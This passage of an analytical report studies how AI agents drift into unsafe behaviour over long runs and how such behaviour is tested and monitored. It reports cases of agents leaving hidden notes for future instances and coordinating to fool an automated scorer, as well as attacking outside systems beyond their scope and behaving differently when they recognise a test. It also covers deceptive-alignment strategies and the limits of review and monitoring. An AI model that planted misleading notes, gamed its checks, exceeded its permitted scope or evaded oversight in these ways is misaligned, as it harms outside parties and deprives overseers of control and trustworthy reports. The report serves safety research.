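A stored lesson can also be correct and still make an agent less safe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, studied skills, which are reusable instructions for procedures such as publishing a web page or recovering from an error. They drew most of these from successful runs on harmless tasks, and none contained a harmful aim. They gave five models matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests from three sets of agent tests, with and without relevant skills.

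The skills raised success on harmless requests by 10.3 percentage points on average. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by 10.3 points, from about 43 to 53 per cent. The increase appeared for every model in every set of tests. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. When given general instructions for handling household objects, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in and switched the microwave on.

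Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same harmful request, one with skills and one without. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a test that checked only for that would have missed them.

The requests were harmful from the start, so these results don't show that skills lead an agent to seek out harm. They also don't cleanly separate willingness from ability, since some runs without skills may have been safe only because the agent didn't know how to begin.

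When the researchers supplied skills at random instead of ones that suited the request, the rate of unsafe actions was 43.4 per cent, almost the same as with no skills. Unrelated text of the same length lowered the rate to 39.1 per cent. The longer context therefore can't explain the increase, which seems to come from having instructions that fit the task.

Zhang and colleagues revised the skills over 100 rounds, keeping changes that helped on harmless tasks without ever checking them against harmful requests. These revisions raised success on harmless tasks by another 9.6 points on average, but they also raised the rate of unsafe actions by 4.9 points. An agent that refines its own procedures this way could become less safe even without any bad experiences to learn from.

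As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, raw records did less damage than the conclusions drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues replaced each skill with the record of the run behind it, in tests of one model, Qwen3-30B. On the household tests, the rate of unsafe actions was 70.7 per cent with the records, 86.7 per cent with the skills and 71.3 per cent with neither. On the other two sets of tests, the rate was about 6 points higher with the skills than with the records. Skills are written as instructions rather than as descriptions of a single run, which may be why models follow them more readily. But the skills also differed from the records in length and wording, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

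## When an agent arranges its own later situation on purpose

An agent can also write a misleading note to influence what a later session does. In deliberate setup, for example, the office agent keeps to its spending limit but writes "approved by manager" in its notes so that a later session will place an order the manager has not approved. The later session then breaks the limit while believing it is following the rules.

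For this to work, the agent needs an aim that lasts until the order goes through, or it would have no reason to influence a later session. It must also be able to predict how the note will change that session's behaviour, and it needs a channel to the session, such as a file, a summary or a shared computer system.

Ordinary planning can have all of these features. An agent that writes "the caterer closes at five" is also trying to influence a later session. The false approval is different because it gets the later session to cross a limit the agent would respect now. Mythos 5 was planning ahead when it published a package and waited for its target to install it, but that plan changed what the model could do, not what it was willing to do.

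### Waiting for a signal

An agent might also simply wait for the right moment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers a hypothetical system that comes out of training with a different goal from the one its developers reward. If the system knows that training will change it whenever it acts on its own goal, it can protect that goal by doing what the developers want until training ends. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment" and calls the later switch to the system's own goal "defection".

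Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond the next training update, since a system with a shorter-term goal would pursue it immediately. The system must also have some idea of what training rewards and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

In one example, developers train a robot to go to corner A of a grid, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B. The robot has two training runs, then three runs after training ends. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in all three later runs.

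To do this, the agent must be able to tell when training is over. Developers can make training resemble real use, but they can't remove every difference. In real use, an agent may run for longer or have more memories than it did in training. It may also come across the answer to a calculation that no one could complete during training, such as the factors of a particular very large number.

Even a robot that can't tell the difference might gamble. If it goes to B with probability p in each run, until training changes it, the expected number of visits to B is

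p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)².

By this formula, the best value of p is 5/9, or about 0.56, though Hubinger and colleagues give about 0.61. The gamble yields 1.13 visits on average, barely more than the 1 visit from always going to B. The robot gets through both training runs undetected only 20 per cent of the time.

Gambling works much better when training is long and use is far longer. With 1,000 training runs under the same rules, the best p is about 1 in 1,000, and the robot has a 37 per cent chance of finishing training without visiting B.

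An agent that can write its own signal, as the office agent does with its false approval, can choose when that signal arrives, whereas a system that waits for its signal cannot.

### Learners that gain from changing their inputs

A system can also learn from training to arrange its later inputs without planning anything. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a program that recommends news articles and gets a score for predicting what readers will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. They call a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

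A system could gain from changing its inputs but never learn to, because its training method doesn't reward it for the later effects. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, and they tested whether changing the training method could reveal it.

In one test, a learner played a repeated game against its own previous choice, cooperating or defecting each round. Defecting added half a point to its score in the current round but took a full point off its score in the next. A learner that always defected scored −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperated scored 0. The researchers set the learner to consider only the current round, so it should have defected. Cooperating would mean that it had learned to give up points now to improve its later situation.

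Ordinary training passed this test, with learners almost always defecting. Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best, often failed. Learners that had cooperated earlier were in a better position when the method compared scores, so it kept them. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs, where the learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current score, so cooperation became associated with higher scores.

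Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperative choices benefited a different learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20 per cent in some of the smallest groups.

The same remedy did not work in a simulated news service. Recommenders trained with population-based training were more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. This happened only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good at its task before it can exploit the effect. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would influence readers, it can't show how strong the effect is in a real service.

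### Why random tests give little assurance

As with drifted contexts, testing a model in more randomly sampled contexts does not help if the sample leaves out those where it misbehaves. For example, a model that misbehaves only after a certain signal would pass every test that doesn't include that signal.

A deliberate setup is easier to find than this suggests, because it has to begin somewhere. The session that places the order has a context that the agent prepared for it, but the session that writes the false note is doing ordinary work, which testers and monitors do see. Suppose an agent begins a setup in a share q of ordinary runs, and a reviewer recognises one with probability r. The chance of catching at least one in n runs is

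1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ.

If an agent plants a false note in 1 of every 1,000 runs and a reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of recognising each one, a reviewer who reads 10,000 runs has an 86 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the notes look so ordinary that the reviewer recognises only 1 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. This kind of review cannot catch an agent that only waits, because waiting leaves no trace in the record, and it is less likely to catch one that waits for a signal before it starts to arrange its later situation.

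### Notes from an early Claude Opus 4

The clearest reported attempts by a model to arrange its own later situation come from a 2025 pre-release test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found cases of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even internally, although it thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

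Anthropic published this finding in the model's system card and gave several reasons for caution. Most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The early version was also far too willing to follow harmful instructions of this kind. Anthropic later corrected much of this and believed the released model behaved about as well as others, but did not repeat Apollo's tests. The notes therefore show that a model could try to arrange its own later situation when its prompt encouraged scheming, but they provide little evidence that it would do so in ordinary work.

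In a separate test, Anthropic told Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of the company's computers without permission, and that an earlier session had left notes on its progress. The model read the notes and continued without questioning whether it should, although it generally avoided starting such an attempt itself. Anthropic thinks the model was deferring too much to its past self, as it would to a user.

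Notes from other agents don't always have this effect. In 2026 Anthropic built a simulation in which models could find instructions from other agents for attacking an outside company. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 whose training had deliberately encouraged reward hacking did so in 38 per cent of runs. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend.

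### The agents that shared a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult computer-security tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and hundreds later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Reuters reported that month that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a post about the Reuters story, points out that "future versions" could mean the same agent after compaction, which would be routine, or agents working on unrelated tasks, which would be much more worrying. Routine note-taking is more likely, according to the post, because agents often write notes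 to keep track of their work, and one that has left its sandbox might leave them wherever it is.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mostly supports this view. It reports that the communication often began when an agent left a note as external memory, and other agents found it and realised they could collaborate in the same place. But the first entry on OpenAI's timeline, from a training run on 12 May, is a message asking other agents whether they had found a missing file. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Difficult tasks probably contributed too, since Fortune's *openai agents passed secret notes for months leading up to hugging face* (2026) reports that the models' training in May included tasks that should have been impossible under the rules.

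The early steps were visible, as we would expect from the argument about ordinary contexts. An OpenAI team saw some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the messages' significance. They accidentally cleared the message board, and the agents had built a new one by 8 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They could not see how the scorer worked, because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer. Some agents therefore planned ahead and left programs behind that would report on the scorer afterwards. One reasoned that it would never see the result,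 but that leaving the program would help its peers.

The agent that proposed this idea removed its own program minutes before submitting. It had decided that the little the others might learn did not justify the risk of failing its task. An agent acting only out of habit would have had less reason to make that comparison.

In another case, an agent passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then coordinated hundreds of others, mostly in attempts to fool the scorer.

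These agents had aims that outlasted their own runs and found ways to act on them, but they stated those aims openly in their reasoning. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents. Agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but reasoning about hiding from humans was rare and weak. The newcomer also seems to have been willing to cheat before it received the notes, so nobody had to lead it into cheating.

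The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Each run involved a single model instance working alone. Two of the models also showed some willingness to stop. The early Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task, and the internal research model abandoned its task in reruns that offered an accepted way to quit. A model using the exercise as cover for some other goal would have had less reason to quit. This evidence is reasonably good, but it depends partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and Anthropic studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others.

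### Testing whether an agent planned ahead

To find out whether an agent took a step to get a later benefit, researchers can remove the benefit and see whether the agent still takes the step. For the office agent, they would take the record up to just before it wrote "approved by manager", edit out the benefit, and resample from there.

The result depends on which benefit researchers remove. If they tell the agent that no later session can read the file, it may stop writing any notes, even honest ones. A better test would leave the file readable but tell the agent that the payment system always confirms approvals with the manager directly. That would make a false approval useless without making honest notes less useful.

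| Change to the record | The agent misread an email | It drifted into writing whatever keeps work moving | It planted the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager clearly refuses approval | Stops | May continue | May continue |
| The payment system always asks the manager | Continues | Probably continues | Stops |

The comparison needs many reruns. If the agent writes the note in about 30 per cent of 200 reruns of each version, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. The comparison also works only if the agent notices the change and believes it.

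Krueger and colleagues applied the same idea during training by moving learners between copies of the game. Their work also shows how the test could miss the effects of earlier training. If training has rewarded a model for arranging its later inputs, the model may keep doing so out of habit when the benefit is gone. The test would then correctly find no plan, but it would not reveal that the model learned the behaviour because it was once rewarded.

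In the OpenAI case, researchers would have had to remove the benefit for the whole group. Giving it to another agent would not have been enough, because those agents were willing to help others even when doing so left them worse off. Wijk and colleagues could not run any such test because they had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

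### How seriously to take deliberate setup

Deliberately arranging its own later situation is arguably the most serious way for an agent to reach an unsafe state. Greater ability should reduce many accidental errors, but it would make an agent better at planning. Training might also fail to correct the problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that updates made after a system is caught could improve its planning instead of correcting its goal, until it no longer makes detectable mistakes.

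Training agents to cooperate may add to the danger. The post on the Reuters report suggests that developers might reward every agent in a shared workspace for the group's total score. The agents could learn to care about other agents' scores in general, and the developers might have little control over whose scores they care about.

However, accident and drift explain much of what has happened so far. Anthropic's models were pursuing the tasks they had been given, and many of the notes at OpenAI probably began as ordinary memory. Even the agents that cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face seem to have drifted into it. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

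The agents that left behind programs to study the scorer clearly did so on purpose. But they were trying to pass a test, and there is no good evidence that they wanted to get a later session to break a limit it would otherwise keep to. Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4 come closest to showing such an intent, though the prompts encouraged it.

The lack of other cases is only modestly reassuring, because a successful setup might look like an honest mistake. But if models were developing a general tendency to arrange their own later situations on purpose, less capable models should have made many clumsy attempts first. Investigators have read or scanned a very large number of agent records and found plenty of clumsy cheating but very few attempts of this kind.

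## Why single-step tests look clean and how whole trajectories are tested

Investigators can search the records of finished runs for misbehaviour, but a company has to decide whether to release a model before most of its runs have happened. In Anthropic's alignment tests before release, Mythos 5 behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. It also had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection. But when Anthropic later built simulated exercises resembling the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8.

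An unsafe agent can pass a test for three reasons. The test may leave out contexts that the agent reaches on its own. It may check only the model's answer to a question, when the danger is in what the model does while it works. Or it may score each step separately, when only the sequence is harmful.

In the notation used earlier, the average failure rate in use is Σ d(s) f(s), where d(s) is how often the agent meets context s and f(s) is its failure rate there. A test can mismeasure this rate in three ways, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. A test that leaves out contexts replaces d with weights the tester chose. A test that asks the agent questions replaces f with its rate of wrong answers, which may be very different. If the harm lies in the sequence of steps, a judge who sees only one step can't measure f at all.

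### Contexts that no tester chose

As the two-context example showed, sampling more ordinary contexts does not reveal what happens in drifted ones. Late contexts also take a long time to produce. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but that the model's most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. A 24-hour review is too short to complete even one 34-hour run.

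AISI and Anthropic both found revealing contexts by accident. Anthropic's incidents depended on an internet connection that nobody meant to leave open. In AISI's exercises, some instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these faulty instructions. Careful testers normally remove such contradictions, so they don't get to see how an agent handles them.

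AISI has since built tests that start in the middle of a difficult task. The model receives a summary of failed attempts and continues from there, so the tester can study late contexts without waiting for hundreds of real failures. But the tester still chooses the starting point, and the model might never have reached it, or might have reached it with a different summary.

### A correct answer followed by the wrong action

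Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether a model that correctly describes an attack as harmful also refrains from carrying out such an attack. They used the record of AISI's July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer's software.

The researchers stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and had the system compact everything up to that point into a summary. They then corrected the summary's misleading wording, for example by replacing "personas" with "people", and added up to 16 further clarifications. These included that the internet was real, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was out of scope, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the hidden data.

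The researchers started runs from each edited summary. In some, they let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the tool outputs. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They tested nine levels of editing, from none of the 16 clarifications to all of them, with 25 resumed runs at each level.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. Preparing or attempting a harmful action counted as continuing, as did completing one. When the researchers also added a section whose heading ordered it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

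A weakness of the edited summary was that it described the attack as harmful and useless but still included the malicious code in its ranked list of next steps. The model's standing instructions were also not to give up if its first approach failed. Removing the plan while keeping the clarifications would help show how much of the behaviour came from following the plan. Still, a real agent that learns late in a run that its target is a real person would also have a plan in its context.

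Anthropic had inserted one line saying that the target was on the public internet, and this stopped the same model from publishing its package by the original route. Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line came before the model had fully committed to its plan, whereas in AISI's record the model had already created an account and posted a trap for the maintainer.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

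A simple bound helps to explain why the wording matters. Let h be the share of answers in which a model says the attack would harm a real person, and a the share of runs in which it attacks. If it attacked only when it believed that nobody real would be harmed, and its answers reported that belief, a could be no larger than 1 − h. Any excess,

a + h − 1,

is the smallest share of cases in which answers and actions must conflict.

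Suppose a model always says the attack would do harm but attacks in 30 per cent of runs. The excess is 30 per cent (100 + 30 − 100). If the model gives a worrying answer to another question only 60 per cent of the time, the excess is −10 per cent (60 + 30 − 100), so the same attacks no longer prove a conflict. Mythos 5 always attacked, so every admission of harm conflicts with its behaviour.

How the model reaches an answer also matters. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues told models to spend several turns investigating whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly said the maintainer was real. The setting was itself simulated, so it isn't clear what a fair-minded investigator should have concluded.

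Anthropic's experiments found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. Researchers gave several models the records of earlier incidents and asked, right after a harmful step, whether the reasoning had been biased. Opus 5 admitted bias almost every time on all three records. But when it had to choose the next action in the internal research model's record, it almost never declined to go ahead. Mythos 5.1 admitted bias about as often but declined about 75 per cent of the time, so the two models would have looked equally safe from their answers alone.

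Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training. A direct question also interrupts the task, so the model briefly has nothing to finish. Direct questions mostly test whether a model can recognise harm, and Mythos 5 could often recognise it while continuing to attack.

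### Harmless steps that form a harmful sequence

A tester who checks an agent's actions one step at a time can miss a failure. Suppose the office agent looks up a colleague's medical diet for the lunch order, then posts the finished order, with names, to the whole company. The lookup is part of the job, and someone who sees only the post would think it was an ordinary lunch order, not a disclosure of medical information.

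*SafetyDrift* compared ways of detecting such sequences, including a monitor built on the paper's table of probabilities for moving between risk levels (an absorbing Markov chain, in which a run can never leave the final level). The monitor warns when a violation looks likely within the next few steps. It detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 per cent of the violations, with a false-positive rate of 38.2 per cent. Flagging runs at random at that same rate would also detect 38.2 per cent of the violations, so the model's judgements added only about 14 percentage points.

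The monitor had an advantage, because the risk levels it used for its predictions also determined what counted as a violation. Its score would probably have been lower with independent labels of which runs were harmful. The comparison still supports the point that a judge needs to know what the agent has already read and done.

Even a judge with the full record may have trouble finding where a run went wrong. HINTBench, the source of the hotel and banking examples, contains 629 trajectories, 523 risky and 106 safe, with an average of 33 steps. It tests whether a detector can tell if a trajectory is risky, find the risky steps, and name the type of failure.

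Strong language models did well at recognising risky trajectories. But when they had to find the risky steps, they scored below 35 out of 100 on strict F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are correct with the share of risky steps found. Naming the exact type of failure was harder still. Guard models, which developers train to flag unsafe content, also transferred poorly to these trajectories.

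High scores on whole trajectories can mislead because most trajectories in the collection are risky. A detector that flagged everything would be right 83 per cent of the time and have an F1 score of 91. The 106 safe runs are also too few to measure false alarms precisely. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3 per cent.

False alarms matter far more in ordinary use than on HINTBench, because risky runs are much rarer. If a detector caught 95 per cent of risky runs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe ones, about 99 per cent of its flags on HINTBench would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 were risky, about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

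An evaluation of the whole run also comes too late to prevent harm. To stop an agent before it sends the email or makes the payment, a monitor has to recognise the dangerous step from only the record up to that point, which is harder than finding the step afterwards.

### Records, reruns and borrowed histories

Judging recorded trajectories is the only method that shows what agents have done with real tools and real people. It needs no simulation, and the agent reached every state by itself. But it can only find failures that have already happened, under the conditions that existed at the time, and a search can miss them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it thought might involve internet access, but the search missed others that did, including the Opus 4.6 incident.

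In the later scan of 481 million transcripts, a filter first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. The filter could have missed failures without such signs, and Anthropic notes more generally that its researchers couldn't check every judgement its grading models made.

Resampling can help to show why a recorded failure happened. Its main limitation is that it starts from a state somebody has selected, usually because something went wrong there. If an agent reaches state s with probability P(s) and then fails with probability P(F | s), the contribution to overall risk is

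P(s) × P(F | s).

Resampling from a given point estimates only how likely the agent is to fail once it gets there. If an agent fails in half of all reruns from that point, the risk is small if it reaches the point once in a million runs, but large if it does so every week.

The record before the decision can also distort the result. It may already contain harmful actions, which the model then continues, and when testers change one part of it, the change may contradict text elsewhere. AISI reduced the risk of contradictions by compacting the record first and editing the summary, so the model did not also read a thousand earlier steps based on the opposite facts. However, this tested how the model behaves after compaction, which may differ from how it behaves with the full record.

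More reruns don't remove these problems. Two hundred replies from one point in a transcript give a precise estimate for that point, but they are evidence about only one situation. For example, when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about harm after dangerous and harmless actions, replies after the same action were so alike that more of them would have added very little precision.

Researchers can compare several models in the same state by giving them another model's history, which is useful when a new model hasn't had time to produce its own failures. But the new model might never have reached that state itself, and it may notice that it didn't write the history. The results can be wrong in either direction, because the model might resist or continue a bad course of action that it would never have started.

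The choice of record can also change which model looks safest. In Anthropic's replays of the three incidents, Opus 5 always declined to go ahead on Mythos 5's record but almost never declined on the internal research model's.

Most of these replays also ended after one turn. In a longer version, Anthropic started each run at the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company, and let each model take up to ten actions. Mythos 5.1 stopped the attack most often, but only in about 14 per cent of runs. The research model stopped in 5.5 per cent, Mythos 5 in less than 1 per cent, and the other six models never stopped.

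### Simulating the whole run

A full simulation lets an agent produce most or all of its own history. In Petri, a testing tool that AISI uses, another language model simulates the agent's environment. It reads each of the agent's commands and makes up a plausible result, so the agent can attack a simulated website instead of a real one. This measures both how often the agent reaches dangerous states and what it does in them, but only in the kinds of situations the researchers set up.

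Anthropic ran simulated exercises that gave agents a target on a seemingly realistic internet, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the agent even once faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outside system.

AISI built 100 scenarios on a related theme, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a security exercise. It recorded how far the agent went towards attacking someone else's software, with an attempt to deliver malicious code as the last stage. The table shows the four models' results in both tests.

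| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic | Attempted delivery of malicious code, Järviniemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in both tests, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1's rate was about a hundred times higher in Anthropic's exercises than in AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the model running its simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would do harm in ordinary work, because nobody knows how often ordinary work creates the conditions in these tests.

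Anthropic's results also don't show steady improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were far better than Mythos 5, but only slightly better than Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21 and 22 per cent, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest, at 12 per cent. Anthropic warns against reading much into the models' exact order, so the safest conclusion is that Mythos 5 was unusually bad.

In AISI's test, a low attack rate didn't always reflect restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble getting an account. A more capable version might therefore attack more often without being more willing to. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also mostly cited obstacles when they held back, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

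The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low for a different reason. Its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs hit the context limit before their planned end. AISI had switched compaction off, so those runs stopped there.

Simulations also add biases. The invented world can contain contradictions, or people whose messages sound like a language model. AISI used Opus 5 to invent the tool outputs and classify the results, including those of Opus 5 itself. A model may find text by another copy of itself especially natural or easy to recognise, and this test can't show which.

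### Replaying ordinary work

How an agent behaves in a security exercise is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary tasks such as booking rooms. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* therefore also uses tasks from real use, which the researchers summarise and run through their testing system. OpenAI has built simulations from its employees' work with Codex to forecast misbehaviour.

This brings the tester's mix of tasks closer to the real one. However, the tasks are what people asked of earlier models, and people give better models more ambitious work. A summary may also leave out the awkward details that would have caused trouble. Once the new model acts differently from the old one, the original tool outputs no longer apply, and the tester has to simulate what follows.

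Replays are also weak at finding rare failures. If none of n independent tasks leads to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 3,000 tasks, that is one failure in 1,000. An exercise designed to provoke failures can reveal them much sooner but can't show how common they are, so a company needs both methods.

### Better behaviour or recognition of the test

Better alignment training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' better results, according to XenoSpectrum's account of Anthropic's October assessment. But AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

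A model that thinks the websites and people in a test are fake may do things it would not do to real ones, and the test will then overstate the danger. But if the model thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of AISI's simulated runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45 per cent of the time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to do so. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of a test much more often and were also better at identifying one when asked.

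Test recognition probably doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5.1 attacked in far fewer runs than Mythos 5. As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5 to attack in 60 per cent of runs, but never attacked when it recognised a test. If it were equally likely to recognise the test in every run, it would have to do so in 99.5 per cent of them to bring the attack rate down to 0.3 per cent, which seems too high.

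But recognition may not be equally likely in every run. A test probably looks most suspicious when it offers an easy opportunity to do wrong, which is also when the model would otherwise be most likely to misbehave. If recognition happened only in runs where the model would otherwise attack, a rate of about 60 per cent would be enough. Models also don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, so counting how often they mention a test may miss some of the effect of recognising it.

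Anthropic has some direct evidence for the training explanation. The version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in accepting failure scored lower for biased reasoning than the released version, and both came from the same earlier model. In Opus 5, the average score fell from about 4.4 early in training to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning at the time, so it could not have trained the model to do well on that measure. However, these scores also came from simulations, and the same training could have made the models better at recognising tests.

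The harmful runs in Anthropic's exercises complicate both explanations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and when they did reach it, they were less likely to do serious harm. This looks like a real difference in behaviour, but these tests don't show what the models do when they wrongly believe they are in a simulation.

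One of OpenAI's models poses the opposite problem. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of AISI's runs, but in 89 per cent it said that its tool results were made up. It might have behaved better if it had believed the results.

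Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still treat such behaviour as important evidence. The attacks went outside the task's limits even inside a simulation, and the incidents show that a model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, although the work was real. An agent that allows itself to do harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous, even if that belief is usually correct in tests.

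Better simulations would reduce the uncertainty, though models are also getting better at recognising them. A stronger check would compare the same model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in closely monitored real work. If the model improved because it recognises tests, it should do worse in real work than in tests of similar situations, whereas if training explains the improvement, the results should be closer. Finding enough similar situations would be difficult, because real work probably rarely combines an impossible task with an open route to somebody else's computer.

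## What brings an agent back to safe behaviour

A remedy can make an agent less likely to enter an unsafe state, less likely to do harm while it is there, or more likely to leave. Several modest improvements can add up to a large one. In the two-context example with 5 per cent recovery, the risk over 500 steps is 13.4 per cent. Improving any one of the three by a factor of two leaves the risk at 7 per cent or more, while improving all three reduces it to 2.7 per cent.

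### Keeping the agent out of unsafe states

One way agents drift is by forgetting their instructions. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI trained it to remember instructions over long runs. The new version stayed aligned for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI also built new tests from observed failures and found that models that did better on them behaved more safely in use. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

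Better memory helps only if the agent once had the right instruction and forgot it. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents didn't specify which systems were in scope, so those models had no scope limit to remember. Limiting a model's activations might also prevent some persona drift, though the method's developers didn't test it on agents that use tools.

Developers can also stop rewarding the habits that lead agents to behave unsafely. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, learned in flawed training tasks, is the main reason some of its models try to break out of their sandboxes. It has been fixing or removing such tasks and believes this has helped its recent models, but it hasn't confirmed the cause.

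### Practising with an expert

Any agent will reach some bad states, and an agent that has only copied good work has no examples of what to do in them. The racing program had this problem, and training it on more laps by its human demonstrator didn't help.

Ross and colleagues dealt with this by a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the racing game it works like this:

1. The expert drives a lap, and the program learns to copy the steering.
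2. The program drives a lap itself, mistakes included. For every image on the screen, the expert supplies the steering that they would have chosen.
3. The developer adds these images and answers to the earlier ones and retrains the program on the whole collection.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then keeps the version that does best in a separate test.

Each round adds the states that the latest version of the program reaches, so the training data come to resemble the mix of states the program encounters when it runs. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each, the program never fell off the track. An earlier method that also trained on states the program itself reached still produced about two falls a lap after 20 rounds.

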